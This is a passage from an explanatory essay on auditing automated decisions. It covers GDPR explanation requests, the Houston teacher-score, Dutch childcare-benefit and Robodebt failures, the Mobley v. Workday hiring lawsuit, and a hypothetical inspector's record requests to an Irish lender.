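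That study covered app vendors holding an email address, not lenders, and was more about copies of data than explanations. In a more relevant 2022 study by Jacob Dexe and colleagues, volunteers in five countries asked 26 insurance companies how they had set the volunteers' premiums, and the replies had many omissions. Some insurers could reasonably have doubted that the right covered their pricing. All three studies predate the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on explanations, so companies may answer better now. But the Hamburg fine suggests that poor replies persisted well after the GDPR took effect.

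### Three public-sector failures

Public bodies have to justify their decisions too, and three well-documented cases show what happened when they couldn't.

Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to evaluate teachers, and sometimes to dismiss them. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers asked for the data, formulas and code they needed to recalculate their scores. SAS treated these as trade secrets, and the district neither had them nor had ever verified a score. The district also said that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's.

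In May 2017 a federal court rejected most of the teachers' constitutional claims but let the claim about fair procedure go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to find a mistake. The judge did not think SAS should have to publish its secrets, but thought the district should stop relying on a secret algorithm if it was incompatible with fair procedure. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

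The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and reclaimed the full benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. When parents asked what they had done wrong, the authority frequently did not tell them which document was missing. Some who later requested their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. The authority also used a risk model to choose which applications to check. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials who checked them were given an application's high risk score but no reasons for it.

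In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully, including in the risk model. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year. Parents who qualified as victims could receive at least €30,000 in compensation.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared people's benefit records with their annual income from tax data. When there was no better evidence, the software divided that income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while unemployed for the other half. The software would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculate a debt that the person didn't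 owe.

The agency asked people to disprove such debts with payslips that were often years old. The record contained no evidence of their earnings in each fortnight, which the law required. In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. In 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts, and a Royal Commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

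These failures need different remedies. In Houston, nobody could tell whether the scores were right, and access to the calculation might have shown whether a teacher's score was correct. In Australia, the calculation was simple, so a more sophisticated explanation method would have added nothing. One sentence would have exposed the flaw: "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight."

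In the Dutch childcare benefits case, giving reasons for the risk scores could have revealed the use of nationality. But officials openly demanded full repayment after small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that policy until 2019, so parents lost even when they understood the rule.

A fault can also continue after it has been exposed. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the rulings received little publicity, and the scheme continued for more than two years. When an organisation has lost a case, an inspector should therefore ask whether it corrected that decision and what it changed for everyone else.

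### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent current lawsuit over automated hiring may depend partly on who kept which records. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025, the federal court in northern California preliminarily approved a collective age claim, which let other applicants join. In June 2026, it also allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday is headquartered there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

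The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The three disputed features came from two companies, used different training data, and operate only if a customer switches them on. As of early December, the court had not ruled on these requests. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) lists the class-action hearing for March 2027.

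To belong to the age collective, a person must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application. Workday argues that there is no evidence it did so for the people who joined. A rejected applicant has almost no way to know, because the employer chose the settings and Workday ran the software. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled some of the features, but that list can't establish whether a feature processed a particular application. A log entry for each application, naming the feature and its output, could settle the question for either side. If nobody kept such a log, the court will have to decide who bears the consequences.

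Workday's objection to a single nationwide case is still strong, because employers can use the same product differently. One employer might ignore the scores while another rejects everybody below a threshold, and the plaintiffs need evidence of the software's effect at both.

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 argue that the hiring platform Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would let applicants see and dispute them. In Minnesota, patients and families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth relied on software called nH Predict to end payment for care. A judge let their contract claims continue in February 2025. UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that clinical staff would make these decisions, so records of what those staff reviewed could matter more than the details of the model.

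### Inspecting the lender

Suppose an inspector visits our lender in Ireland in November 2028, after several complaints about refusals. The inspector's requests might look like this.

| Request | Record that answers it | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| List every system that affects decisions about applicants | An inventory with versions, suppliers and the legal reasoning for each classification | A tool that one department bought without telling anybody |
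| Show that the credit model meets the AI Act | The vendor's declaration and technical documentation, or proof of when the vendor first sold the model | Documents for a different version |
| Run application 48213 again | Stored inputs, scorecard 3.2 and the pass mark of that day | The vendor has deleted the old version |
| Show that the reasons in the letters were true | The letters, and a calculation of the reasons from the stored points | Only the template remains |
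| Show that reviewers can change decisions | Notes, times, overturned refusals and results from planted errors | A list of approvals with no notes |
| Compare results for men and women, and by age | Outcomes for all applicants, including those approved | Records of refusals only, or missing data on sex |
| Show that nobody has altered or removed records | Codes held by the auditor, and a count of letters sent | Nobody outside the lender ever received the codes |
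| Show what complaints have changed | A register linking each complaint to its cause and to similar cases | The lender corrected one case and closed the file |

The inspector should choose the cases, because a lender that chooses them will send its best ones. If 2% of refusal letters give a wrong reason, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The inspector would need 149 letters for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A lender that uses a scorecard can avoid sampling by recalculating the reasons for every refusal and comparing them with the letters.

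For a more complicated model, the inspector should ask to run the model rather than accept only a report of SHAP values, since a company can choose settings that hide a factor. If a vendor hosts the model, the lender needs a contract that lets an inspector run it. Otherwise, the inspection may be delayed while the lender waits for the vendor, which has no reason to hurry.

The last request in the table may be the most revealing. The complaints register contains the loan officer's warning in March that old card balances might have affected other applicants. The inspector asks for every refusal since January in which the balance was more than 30 days old and a newer one would have changed the result. A lender that stored the date of each balance can list the refusals based on old balances in minutes, then ask the bureau or the applicants for newer ones. If it stored only the percentage of the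 limit in use, it cannot find these applicants, most of whom will not know they have reason to complain.
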